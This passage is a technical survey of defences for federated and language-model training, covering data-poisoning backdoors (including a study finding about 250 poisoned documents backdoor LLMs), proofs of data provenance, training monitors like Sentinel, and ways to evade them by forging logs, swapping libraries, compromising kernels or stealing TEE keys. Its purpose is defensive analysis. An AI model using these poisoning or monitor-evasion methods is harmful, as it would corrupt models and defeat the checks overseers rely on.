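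Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor using only clean images with correct labels. The attacker looks for genuine examples whose combined gradient resembles the gradient of poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 91% of the time for an attacker who could see the model and 68% for one who could not, compared with 99% for an ordinary backdoor made with altered images. The first two figures varied between runs by 13 and 19 points. The researchers trained one model in one place for many epochs, so a few local epochs on one device among 100 could have a much smaller effect.

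Shumailov and colleagues note that the attack code could be outside the training program, in the operating system or the disk, wherever software handles file requests. The program then requests one image and receives another, and Sentinel's trace shows an ordinary call to `load`.

An attacker can also influence the order by manipulating the random seed. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists what else depends on random numbers, including the initial weights, the split between training and test data, and the random crops and colour changes that many programs apply to images. It cites work in which controlling those image changes was enough to plant a backdoor without reducing overall accuracy. It also reports that some machine-learning frameworks set seeds from a fixed string or the system clock, which an attacker may be able to predict. In federated learning, the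 server supplies the initial weights, but batches and image changes usually depend on the device.

One remedy is to make the seed depend on the data. In a scheme by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, the trainer computes it as:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_n), r)

The d's are the training examples, H is a hash function and r is a short random number that the trainer picks. Changing one bit of any example produces an unrelated order, so an attacker can't design examples to fit an order chosen in advance. The attacker can still try many values of r and keep the most useful one.

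Another remedy is to take the randomness from a public source, so that the trainer cannot choose convenient batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving that a trainer has removed someone's data from a model, does this and shows that each epoch then has only as many possible batches as one pass through the dataset requires. For 600 images in batches of 50, that is 12, whereas a trainer with a free choice could pick from more than 10⁷³.

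A federated server could combine the two ideas. Each device would first send a hash of its dataset, the server would then send the round's challenge, and both sides would derive the order from the hash and the challenge. The device would have no r to choose and would have to fix its data before it knew the order. The recorder would also need to check that each batch contained the right images, in case the operating system supplied others.

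### How few poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker who controls only the data needs a lot of it to poison a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for matching data to model size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

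For each of these eight set-ups, Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean text at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, each with a different random seed, for 72 in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly garbled.

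The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the backdoor.

In fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. When the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack still needed about the same number of poisoned ones.

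Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one may need more poisoned examples. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training would survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards. The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to federated learning, where the server averages a poisoned device's update with many others.

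Even so, the result is a problem for anyone relying on a monitor alone, because the monitor would record nothing unusual about the 250 documents. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, someone inspecting the largest dataset by hand would find roughly one poisoned document in every 620,000.

### Proving where the data came from

Since the trace can't reveal false data, *SLAPP* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes) also requires a proof for every step that creates or changes the dataset. It uses proof of execution, which is signed evidence that a given function ran to completion and produced a given output.

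Ordinary proof of execution suits a function that takes one reading and returns it. It doesn't cover inputs from the server or data stored during earlier runs, and training needs both. The server supplies the global weights, the learning rate and the number of epochs, while the dataset builds up on the device over days or weeks. Malware could therefore change a stored reading just before training, and the device could still prove that the right function had run.

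If the data were public, there would be an easy fix. The device could send its signed dataset to the server after each reading, and the server could send it back as an input to the next run. Federated learning rules this out because the server must not see the data. SLAPP therefore keeps the data on the device and stores a hash of them in the Secure world. Each proven run works like this:

1. The server sends a signed request that names the function, its inputs and a counter that rises with every request.
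2. The Secure world checks the signature and the counter. It then turns off interrupts and hashes the program memory together with the request.
3. The function starts in the Non-Secure world. Before using the dataset, it calls `CheckState`, which hashes the dataset and compares the result with the saved hash.
4. The function does its work. If this changes the dataset, the function calls `SetState`, which saves a new hash, but only if the check in step 3 succeeded.
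5. The function passes its output to the Secure world, which signs the output together with the hash from step 2. If the function used a dataset that failed the check, the Secure world refuses to sign.

The server accepts the result only if the signature matches the approved program, the request and the output. The server also has to check that the function's code calls `CheckState` and `SetState` in the right places and never turns interrupts back on.

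Federated training uses three such functions. **Setup** empties the dataset, **Collect** takes one sensor reading and adds it, and **Train** trains the model on the collected readings. In the example below, the sensor measures 9 and then 10, and malware changes the second reading before training.

| Event | Dataset before | State check | Dataset after | Saved hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Initial contents | Passes | Empty | H(empty) |
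| Collect | Empty | Passes | 9 | H(9) |
| Collect | 9 | Passes | 9, 10 | H(9, 10) |
| Malware changes 10 to 4 | 9, 10 | None | 9, 4 | H(9, 10) |
| Train | 9, 4 | Fails | 9, 4 | H(9, 10) |

The device can't produce a proof for Train, so the server discards the update. Restoring an older copy of the dataset, with only the 9 in it, would also fail. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes don't explain which hash the Secure world holds before the first Setup, so whoever builds the system has to install one that matches the new device's memory.

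This design also limits two of the attacks that use genuine examples. Malware can stop Collect from running, but the server requested that reading and will detect that the proof is missing. An attacker also can't reorder batches, because the published training algorithm uses the whole dataset at every step.

### The simulated attacks and the claim of 100%

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built a prototype smart meter from a small microcontroller board and a separate energy-metering module. They simulated four attacks on it while it was reporting readings rather than training a model. When reporting, the device adds random noise to each reading so that the electricity company can estimate how consumption is distributed across many homes without learning any one home's exact use. The device stores some of its earlier random choices in a table for reuse, and SLAPP protects this table the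 same way it protects a training dataset.

| What the attacker changed | When SLAPP detected it |
|---|---|
| The function that clears the table | At the end of Setup |
| The function that reads the meter and adds noise | At the end of Collect |
| The table, between Setup and Collect | At the state check in Collect |
| The noisy reading, before it reached the server | When the server compared it with the signature |

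Two more simulated attacks targeted federated training, in which the same meter learned to forecast electricity use. One changed the dataset before training, the other changed the trained weights afterwards, and SLAPP detected both. Each of the six attacks altered something that the protocol hashes or signs, so the tests mainly confirm that the prototype works as designed.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes claim that SLAPP separates poisoned data from authentic data with true positive and true negative rates of 100%, even if the attacker knows how it works. These rates follow from SLAPP's design and their definition of authentic data, not from measurements over many attempts. They count data as authentic if approved code collected them and nobody has changed them since. Whether such data are also true depends on several assumptions.

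**The approved code has no exploitable bug.** Suppose the function that reads the sensor mishandles an unusual value and lets an attacker take control. The program in memory is still the approved one, interrupts are still off, and the Secure world still signs the result. An execution trace might show the function leaving its permitted path, so SLAPP and Sentinel would work better together than either does alone.

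**Nobody tampers with the hardware.** In the prototype, the board receives its readings from the separate metering module. The proof covers what the board did with those readings, but not what happened inside the module or on its connection to the board.

SLAPP would classify a reading as authentic even if the sensor were faulty or missed some of what it was supposed to measure. For example, if some of a home's electricity bypasses the meter, the meter correctly reports the rest, but the reading understates the home's total use.

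Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest adding a robust aggregation rule for physical attacks and false scenes, which are outside their threat model. This has the same benefits and drawbacks as a filter behind Sentinel.

### Checking readings against each other

Some false readings contradict other readings. In a water tank with straight sides, for example, the level has to rise or fall with the flow:

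area × change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time

If the tank has an area of 2 m², and water enters at 0.03 m³ per second and leaves at 0.01 m³ per second, the level must rise by 5 cm in five seconds. An attacker who fakes a steady level also has to fake flows that match it.

Nijsse and colleagues used relations like this as an entry test for federated training. They extracted the rules automatically from clean records, and the server accepts a device's update only after the device shows that its training batch obeys them. The device can show this with a zero-knowledge proof, which keeps the readings private. The test accepted all 25 honest datasets from three water systems, two of them physical test plants and one a simulation.

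The test was less successful with readings recorded during real attacks on one of the test plants. With five rules it detected 12 of 35 attacks, and with nine it detected 20. The rest either affected equipment that no sensor measured or stayed within normal variation. Nijsse and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the rules and adjusted the poisoned data to obey them. With nine rules, the test still prevented 78% of the damage to the detector's ability to recognise the targeted attacks, though the margin of error was wide (57% to 97%).

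The test assumes that the device trains on the batch it checked. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge that a device could check honest data and then train on different data. A monitor like Sentinel could help detect this switch if its recorder hashed the batch the program used in training.

### Photos, scraped text and human labels

Electricity forecasting suits SLAPP unusually well because the approved code can read the meter itself and the correct answer for each forecast is a later reading, so nobody has to label the data. Other kinds of data depend on people and events that the device can't observe.

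| Data | What a proven history could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Meter readings | Approved code read the meter | Whether the meter measured all the electricity |
| Photos | An approved camera program took the picture | Whether the scene was real and the label correct |
| Scraped text | A website supplied this text at a certain time | Whether its author meant to poison a model |
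| Human labels | A person chose this label in an approved program | Whether the label is right |

A typical photo library has even less history. It contains downloads, edited pictures and images from friends, and the owner often deletes photos. An attacker may have written some of the scraped text, and a perfect record of the download would then only show that the poisoned text was downloaded unaltered. Souly and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. They also note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

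For data like these, a device can still make a commitment, a short value that binds it to one dataset without revealing the data. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) uses a hash tree for this. The device hashes each example with its label, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Changing any label changes the root. The device can later prove that one image belongs to a set of 600 by revealing that image and about ten hashes.

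A commitment would strengthen Sentinel. The device could register the root when it collects the data, and the recorder could recompute it when the program loads them. The roots would differ if someone relabelled the sandals in between, but they would match in every round if the sandals already had the wrong labels at registration. Replay against committed data has the same limit, because the verifier repeats the training with the same false labels and gets the same result. Berghoff states that the method guarantees which data the trainer used, but not that those data are free of manipulation.

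Small additions can also escape checks on which data a trainer used. Choi and colleagues re-ran part of the training of GPT-2, a small language model, and could detect undeclared text even when it made up only 5% of one stretch of the run. But that was still about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

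Somebody therefore has to check the data itself for poison. In 2020, Berghoff recommended combining automatic detectors with manual inspection of a small sample, but considered the detectors unreliable against sophisticated attacks. In federated learning, a detector has to run on the device. The operator could build it into the monitored program so that the trace would show that it ran. Any poisoned image that the detector missed would still reach the training loop.

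## Whether the recorder can be trusted

The examples so far assume that the recorder receives an accurate record of what the training program did. If malware can change that record before it reaches the TEE, device A can run a malicious optimizer, return 1.82 and still send the log of an honest run. The signature will be valid, because it protects the log only after the TEE receives it.

### What Sentinel has to trust

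Zhang and colleagues name four things that Sentinel's reports depend on. The table shows what each does and what an attacker could achieve by controlling it.

| Part | Its job | If an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted reporting code | Reports each step and each change to a key variable | The log can omit real steps or include invented ones |
| Privileged code that manages memory | Keeps the settings read-only and other programs out of the training program's memory | Malware can change both the training and the reporting code |
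| TEE | Stores the log and signs it | The attacker can rewrite the log or sign a false one |
| Hardware | Keeps ordinary software out of the TEE's memory | Ordinary malware can reach the log and perhaps the key |

They also assume that the recorder itself contains no mistakes.

Trusting the inserted code is a substantial assumption, because a Sentinel report contains no evidence that the code was in the program that ran. The signature covers the trace, the variable record, the update and the challenge, but not a hash of the program. Malware could replace the training program with a short script that sends the recorder the expected messages and then submits a weight of 8.02. The TEE will sign the result unless it checks the program in some way that Zhang and colleagues don't describe.

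*TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for microcontrollers designed for attackers who will try to remove the reporting code. Before the program starts, the processor's Secure world locks the program's code against changes, hashes it, and turns off interrupts from ordinary software. It also prevents ordinary software from undoing the lock. Every report includes the hash, so the verifier can check that the reporting code was present and stayed in place.

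Doing the same on a Raspberry Pi would take more work. TRACES runs on single-core chips with no operating system, where the Secure world can hash all the ordinary program memory at once. On a Pi, the recorder would have to hash the training script, its interpreter and the compiled libraries, then keep them unchanged while other programs run.

### One event on its way to the recorder

In the swapped-optimizer example, line 6 of the training program calls `ascend` instead of `descend`, so the reporting code should send the recorder the message "call `ascend`".

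Zhang and colleagues don't name the software inside their TEE, but OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the Secure world, provides a typical example. The Linux kernel documentation's *OP-TEE (Open Portable Trusted Execution Environment)* includes a diagram of the route from an ordinary program to the TEE. For this event, the route would be:

1. The interpreter reaches the call, and the reporting code writes the message.
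2. A client library passes the message to the Linux kernel.
3. The kernel's OP-TEE driver puts the message in memory that Linux and OP-TEE share, then makes a secure monitor call. An ordinary program can't execute that instruction itself.
4. The firmware switches the processor to the Secure world and starts OP-TEE.
5. OP-TEE passes the message to the recorder, which adds it to the log.

An attacker could interfere at any of these points.

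| Where the message is | What an attacker there could do | What has to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter or client library | Skip the message or change it to "call `descend`" | Protected memory, and a hash of the program in the report |
| Kernel or shared memory | Drop, change or invent messages | A kernel that malware has not taken over |
| Firmware or OP-TEE | The same | Secure boot, which checks this software at startup, and no exploitable bugs |
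| Recorder's log | Delete or rewrite entries | Memory that only the Secure world can reach |

Dropping the message would not help the attacker much, because the server would receive no optimizer call for that training step. Changing the message works better, because an honest run of 240 steps produces a predictable log and the attacker knows exactly which messages to send. Zhang and colleagues rely on this regularity to make logs quick to check, but it also makes a false log easy to write.

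The recorder must therefore identify which program sent each message, and on a Linux device it depends on the kernel to do so. On a microcontroller, the program can call the recorder at one of the Secure world's fixed entry points without going through a kernel. On either kind of device, the recorder could rely less on messages by reading some values, such as the final weights, directly from ordinary memory.

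### The arithmetic below the interpreter

Even if every message arrives unchanged, the log covers only what the reporting code can observe. Sentinel's reporting code is in the interpreter that runs the training script, and the script does very little of the arithmetic. When the script calls the backward pass, a compiled training library does the computation and may use a separate numerical library to multiply arrays. The interpreter regains control when the result is ready.

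Suppose someone replaces the compiled library with a version that reverses the sign of every gradient. The script calls the backward pass as usual, and the library returns 18 instead of −18. The right routine produced the gradient and the right optimizer used it, so the trace and the variable record both look like those of an honest run, and A returns 1.82. The attacker doesn't have to time the interference, as they would to overwrite a gradient during a run.

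A hash of the library would expose the replacement but not an attack on the library while it is running. This gap matters because flaws that attackers can exploit at run time are common in widely used machine-learning software, including PyTorch and TensorFlow (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*).

The operator can also add reporting code to the compiled libraries, but this means recording far more events. The alternative is to hash the libraries, lock their code and have the server trust them. That may be reasonable for a well-tested library, but the list of trusted parts should then include it.

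When the script sends work to an accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), the accelerator does the calculations on its own cores, often in its own memory. Reporting code on the main processor can therefore record that the script requested a multiplication, but not whether the accelerator multiplied the right numbers.

### What a Raspberry Pi can protect

Zhang and colleagues built their prototype on the Raspberry Pi 5. Its processor supports TrustZone's Secure and Non-Secure worlds, but *Raspberry Pi 5*, the official page for the board's version of Trusted Firmware-A, ARM's open-source startup firmware, warns that this version "isn't secure". The Secure world uses ordinary memory that the Non-Secure world can also reach, and the chip doesn't seem to have a controller that could block access to part of it.

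In *Raspberry Pi 3*, the OP-TEE developers similarly warn that their software for that older board is only for education and prototyping, because the board lacks the hardware for secure boot and protected memory. They don't support the Raspberry Pi 4, and their list of boards doesn't include the Raspberry Pi 5.

Secure boot has improved since then. Raspberry Pi's *Security architecture* describes a chain of checks that owners can turn on, including on boards with the Raspberry Pi 5's chip. Code built permanently into the chip checks the bootloader's signature. The bootloader then checks the image that contains the kernel, and won't run that image if the check fails.

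These checks cover nothing loaded after the kernel. The interpreter and training script are normally on the main file system, which the device can encrypt but the signature on the boot image doesn't cover. Secure boot also can't rule out that malware took over the kernel after startup.

Raspberry Pi also provides a tool that uses a co-processor to sign data with a secret unique to the device. This could make the key harder to steal. However, malware that controls the operating system might not need to steal the key if it could use the co-processor to sign a false log.

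Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they protected the recorder's memory. If they used ordinary memory, malware that took over the kernel could rewrite the log and perhaps read the signing key. Their threat model excludes such malware, so this doesn't contradict their claims about weaker attacks. But if the server can trust the kernel, the kernel could keep and sign the log itself, and the TEE would add little. The prototype is useful for measuring the monitoring's overhead, but it doesn't show that the log would be safe if the kernel were compromised.

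A real deployment needs a better-protected board. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, list what their own system, which proves that a microcontroller ran a given model, requires:

- secure boot for the Secure world's software;
- permanent storage that only the Secure world can use;
- control over direct memory access, which lets other parts of the chip read and write memory without going through the processor; and
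- Secure-world code with no exploitable bugs.

The last requirement is a good reason to keep the recorder small. Kiri and colleagues left the model's code outside the Secure world, which reduced the trusted code by 95.64% compared with earlier designs. Sentinel also has less trusted code than schemes that run training inside the TEE.

### An owner with the device in hand

Secure boot helps against a dishonest owner only if someone else controls the boot key. On a Raspberry Pi, the customer generates the key that signs the boot image, and the board permanently stores a hash of the matching public key. Owners who set up their own boards can therefore sign any kernel, including one that sends the recorder false messages. If the server's operator sets up the boards before handing them out, an owner can't simply install a modified kernel.

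An owner can also attack the hardware. Sentinel, TRACES and VECODI all rely on other defences against such attacks. An owner who can read the signing key can write an honest-looking log without running the program, attach a weight of 8.02 and sign both.

Recent research on server processors shows that stealing a key is a realistic concern. These processors offer confidential virtual machines, which the hardware is meant to isolate even from the server's own operator. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX.

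Several attacks have broken that protection. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, cites two, *BadRAM* (2025) and *Battering RAM* (2026), that defeated safeguards meant to keep other software away from protected memory. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from both Intel and AMD systems. SecurityWeek reports that the attack requires physical access and that the stolen keys can also undermine Nvidia's protection for GPUs, letting an attacker run AI work without a TEE. A provider could therefore claim that a training run had hardware protection when it didn't.

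According to SC Media, the attack needs only cheap, widely available electronics, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Intel (2025) said its protection is not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That may be acceptable to a customer who trusts a cloud company's building and staff, but it doesn't help a server checking a dishonest provider that controls its own machines.

Another attack uses only software and needs no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, known as EPYC Milan. AMD ties each signing key to a firmware version so that a flaw in old firmware shouldn't cast doubt on reports from an updated machine. An attacker with the root secret can get around this protection, so a report of up-to-date firmware no longer proves much on those processors.

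None of these results involves TrustZone on a small board, so they don't show how hard it would be to extract a key from a particular sensor. Still, they show that designers should plan for stolen keys. If every device has its own key and the server accepts one update per key in each round, a thief with one device's key can send only one false update per round. If all the devices share a key, the thief can impersonate every device.

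### Signing each step of the data's path

*VERIFIABLEFL*, by Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, presents a system meant to reduce the damage from leaked secrets. The system, a later version of ExclaveFL, is for organisations that train a shared model on their own servers. It runs each task, such as local training or averaging, in an exclave, an isolated environment that protects the task from interference without relying on secrecy.

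A separate security processor holds the signing key, so leaks from the exclave's memory can't help an attacker forge a report. Such leaks could still expose the training data, but in this setting each organisation processes its own data on its own machines.

After each task, the security processor signs a record with hashes of the inputs, the code and the output. For one round with devices A and B, the records would refer to these values:

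| Task | Inputs | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on A | Global weight 2, A's dataset | Training program | 2.18 |
| Train on B | Global weight 2, B's dataset | Training program | 1.98 |
| Average | 2.18 and 1.98 | Averaging program | 2.08 |

An auditor links two records whenever the output of one has the same hash as an input of the other. The links form a graph of how the data moved from the datasets to the finished model. If malware replaces A's result with 8.02 on the way to the server, the averaging record will list 8.02 as an input, but no training record will list it as an output. The auditor can therefore detect changes made between the last optimizer step and the signature, which Sentinel may miss.

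The auditor can also detect:

- a changed program, because its hash isn't on the approved list;
- a changed dataset, because each training record includes a fixed hash of the data;
- a skipped step, such as adding noise for privacy, because its record is missing; and
- an update that the server left out of the average.

The last check is an advantage over Sentinel, which trusts the server. Each organisation also signs its own records, so the auditor knows whom to hold responsible for a mismatch.

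Guo and colleagues still assume that the processor isolates the exclave properly and that the security processor's key stays secret. The attack on EPYC Milan breaks the second assumption, and they tested their prototype on a processor from that generation. The full design would need AMD's cooperation, because AMD doesn't let outsiders change the security processor's firmware. The prototype instead uses a software substitute for the full exclave, which runs at a higher privilege level inside the same virtual machine.

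A record also doesn't include what happened during the task. If a malicious data file exploited a bug in the training program and redirected it to `ascend`, the record would still show approved code, the right inputs and an output of 1.82. The auditor would have to repeat the calculation to discover that 1.82 was wrong.

Guo and colleagues describe each record as proof that the code produced the recorded output from the recorded inputs at least once. A dishonest organisation might therefore run the code with several random seeds and submit only the record it liked best, unless the auditor requires a prescribed seed as an input.

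### Tying an output to one operation

EVOLVE, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, looks inside the virtual machine while the program runs. Its monitor is part of the firmware that starts the virtual machine. A compiler adds checks to the whole program, including its compiled libraries, so EVOLVE can observe code that Sentinel's interpreter can't.

Suppose a program contains two operations, `train` and `evaluate`, and the verifier requests `train`. EVOLVE would then work as follows:

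1. The monitor stores the input and marks `train` as the only operation allowed to write the output. It temporarily treats the shared libraries as part of `train`.
2. While the program runs, almost every write to memory goes through the monitor. The exceptions are writes to local variables on the stack, which is separate from the memory that holds the output.
3. Every indirect call also goes through the monitor, which checks that the call doesn't lead into `evaluate` or the monitor's own code.
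4. At the end, the monitor puts the input, the output and four flags into a report that the hardware authenticates. The flags show whether the operation started, whether it finished, and whether the monitor found any forbidden writes or calls.

If code in `evaluate` tries to change the output from 2.18 to 8.02, the monitor blocks the write and sets a flag, so the verifier knows not to trust the run.

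EVOLVE checks where a value came from, not whether it was calculated correctly. Its rules protect the input, the output and the monitor's own data, but not working values such as the gradient, so it would not detect malicious code overwriting a gradient in the program's working memory. It would also allow a call to `ascend` if that routine were part of `train` or a shared library.

The table compares the three systems on attacks against device A, assuming that the hardware and the monitor work. For VerifiableFL and EVOLVE, device A would have to be a server.

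| Attack | Sentinel | VerifiableFL | EVOLVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a compiled library before the run | The report contains no hash that would show it | The code's hash changes | The program's hash changes |
| Exploit a bug to call `ascend` | The trace shows the call | The record doesn't show it | The monitor allows it if `ascend` belongs to `train` or a shared library |
| Exploit a bug to overwrite the gradient | Detection depends on how the recorder checks the value | The record doesn't show it | The monitor doesn't check the gradient |
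| Replace the finished update | Detection depends on how the update reaches the TEE | No training record matches the update | The monitor blocks the write, or the update doesn't match the report |

A detailed trace would be most useful inside a system like VerifiableFL or EVOLVE, because those systems provide better evidence about which program ran and where its output went.

Chantasantitam and colleagues kept the trusted part of EVOLVE small. The monitor adds only 10.9 KB to the firmware, and computer-checked proofs cover the rules it uses to accept or reject an action. The proofs don't cover the rest of the monitor or the code the compiler adds. EVOLVE also relies on the platform's defences, such as read-only program code and protected return addresses.

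The exclave design places the same trust in the processor as other confidential virtual machines do, and its threat model excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The prototype runs on Intel TDX, one of the systems from which TEE.fail extracted keys. Intel's reports also depend on a signing key in the protected memory of a special program, the kind of secret that exclaves are designed to avoid.

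Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on small classifiers that answered requests, not on training. The current version runs programs directly on the firmware, without an operating-system kernel. Nvidia's GPU drivers need a kernel, and the monitor can't observe what a GPU writes to memory, so EVOLVE can't yet monitor the GPU training used for large models.

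## What monitoring costs on small devices

Each message to the recorder takes processor time, and each log entry takes up memory until the device sends it to the server. Whether a device can spare the time and memory depends heavily on its hardware. A Raspberry Pi 5 is a small computer with gigabytes of memory, while many sensors run on microcontrollers with a few hundred kilobytes.

### Sentinel on a Raspberry Pi 5

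Zhang and colleagues trained three models on Raspberry Pi 5 boards, with and without monitoring. Two were image classifiers, MobileNetV3-Small and a simpler model labelled CNN in the table. The third was an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time, trained to classify film reviews. Each run lasted one epoch and used 64, 128 or 256 examples. The table gives results for the smallest and largest runs, averaged over 64 repetitions.

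| Model and data | Examples | Time without monitor | Time with monitor | Extra time | Memory without monitor | Extra memory | Report | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, FMNIST | 64 | 4.25 s | 4.97 s | 16.8% | 1,044 MB | 9.8 MB | 29.3 KB | 2.7 ms |
| MobileNet, FMNIST | 256 | 15.71 s | 18.70 s | 19.1% | 1,348 MB | 12.6 MB | 118.7 KB | 6.3 ms |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 4.02 s | 4.72 s | 17.4% | 1,278 MB | 3.3 MB | 29.3 KB | 2.7 ms |
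| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 15.20 s | 18.23 s | 20.0% | 1,451 MB | 4.4 MB | 118.7 KB | 6.2 ms |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 0.54 s | 0.60 s | 12.5% | 619 MB | 1.4 MB | 3.5 KB | 2.0 ms |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 2.08 s | 2.44 s | 17.6% | 625 MB | 1.8 MB | 16.5 KB | 2.7 ms |
| LSTM, film reviews | 64 | 5.27 s | 5.73 s | 8.7% | 602 MB | 0.9 MB | 1.9 KB | 1.9 ms |
| LSTM, film reviews | 256 | 19.09 s | 20.85 s | 9.2% | 635 MB | 3.0 MB | 9.8 KB | 2.1 ms |

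Monitoring therefore made training about 9% to 20% slower and increased memory use by less than 1%. (The percentages are the paper's own. Some differ slightly from the times shown, probably because of rounding.)

For MobileNet on 128 FMNIST images, the paper reports an increase of 18.7%, from 8.20 to 9.37 seconds, but those times differ by only 14.3%, a discrepancy too large to be a rounding error. The second time is probably wrong. If two of its digits were swapped and the correct time is 9.73 seconds, the increase would be 18.7%, which fits the other MobileNet results.

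**Run time.** Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to measuring events as they happen and recording them in the TEE. They say overhead is slightly higher for models with more weights. In the largest runs, monitoring added about 12 milliseconds per image for MobileNet, 1.4 milliseconds per image for the CNN and 7 milliseconds per review for the LSTM.

The amount of logging doesn't explain these differences. With 256 examples, the LSTM's report is smaller than the CNN's, but monitoring the LSTM added nearly five times as many seconds. Much of the monitoring work must therefore produce no log output. The reporting code inspects instructions inside the interpreter, and the LSTM may execute more of them because it processes each review in sequence.

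Switching into the TEE probably doesn't account for most of the extra time either. If Sentinel's log entries were 32 bytes each, the largest report would hold about 3,700 of them. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured on an older board, one switch per entry would take 0.17 seconds in total, out of about 3 extra seconds.

The percentages for memory overhead are low partly because the training program itself needs over 600 MB, even for the smallest workload. A recorder that uses several megabytes adds little to that.

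Report size depends on how many operations and variables the recorder has to log for each model. MobileNet has many layers, and its reports are about seven times as large as the CNN's for the same number of images.

Part of the checking time seems to be fixed, because the LSTM's report grows fivefold between the two runs while the checking time rises by only about 12%.

### A budget for one federated run

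These measurements cover a single epoch on one device. The table gives the estimated monitoring overhead for a run on the scale of the attack tests (five local epochs, 30 rounds and 100 devices), using MobileNet with 256 CIFAR-10 images per device. The estimates are based on the assumption that overhead grows in proportion to the number of epochs.

| Cost | One device, one round | One device, 30 rounds | 100 devices, one round | 100 devices, 30 rounds |
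|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training without monitoring | 76 s | 38 min | 2.1 device-hours | 63 device-hours |
| Extra training time | 15 s | 7.6 min | 25 device-minutes | 12.6 device-hours |
| Logs | 0.59 MB | 17.8 MB | 59 MB | 1.8 GB |
| Checking on the server | 31 ms | 0.9 s | 3.1 s | 93 s |

Monitoring increases the time per epoch from 15.20 to 18.23 seconds, which adds about 15 seconds over five epochs. Because the devices train at the same time, each round also takes about 15 seconds longer. The delay would be 25 minutes if they trained one after another.

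The budget is somewhat low for the attack tests. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so dividing them equally among 100 devices would give each device 500. Monitoring would then add about 30 seconds and 1.2 MB per device in each round.

The extra 15 seconds matter most when the server sets a deadline. Monitoring raises a device's finishing time from 76 seconds to 91, so a server that waits 90 seconds would miss the device's update. If devices have different processors, the slowest would miss the deadline first, and the model would learn less from their data.

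The device also has to upload the log, which at 0.59 MB adds about 10% to the 6.1 MB of weights it already sends. On a slow connection of 100 kilobits per second, sending the log would take another 47 seconds, three times as long as the extra computing. If the device compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, the log would be about as large as the compressed weights.

Monitoring overhead probably grows in proportion to the number of epochs, since each epoch repeats the same steps and the extra time grew roughly in proportion to the number of images. This would not hold if the log filled the TEE's memory partway through a round and the device had to stop to send it, or if the processor slowed down as it got hot.

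### From a Raspberry Pi to a microcontroller

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes tested SLAPP on a board with a 110 MHz processor, 256 KB of working memory and 512 KB of permanent storage. The lightest of Sentinel's workloads needs 602 MB, more than 2,300 times the board's working memory. Even the smallest memory increase in the table above, 0.9 MB, is over three times the board's working memory.

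Training on such a board therefore requires a much smaller model and a program written for the purpose. SLAPP's electricity forecaster, an LSTM with eight neurons, needed 32 KB of working memory to train for five epochs on 120 hourly readings. Every proof, whether for collecting a reading or for training, begins with a hash of the 256 KB of program memory. The table shows how long each step took.

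| Step | Check the request and hash the program | Run the function | Total, including the server's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the dataset | 0.65 s | 0.01 s | 0.68 s |
| Collect one reading | 0.65 s | 0.01 s | 0.68 s |
| Train the model | 0.65 s | 3.07 s | 3.76 s |

Collecting one reading takes 0.682 seconds, which is quick compared with training, but the device has to collect 120 of them. Together they take 82 seconds, about 22 times as long as training the model. The whole process takes 86 seconds, and the device spends nearly 80 of them checking requests and hashing the same program.

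The 82 seconds are spread over five days, so the delay hardly matters, but the effect on battery life might. Collecting and storing a reading takes about 8 milliseconds, while the proof for it keeps the processor busy for about two-thirds of a second, roughly 80 times as long. The proof for training takes almost four seconds. The board can't respond to ordinary interrupts during either kind of proof.

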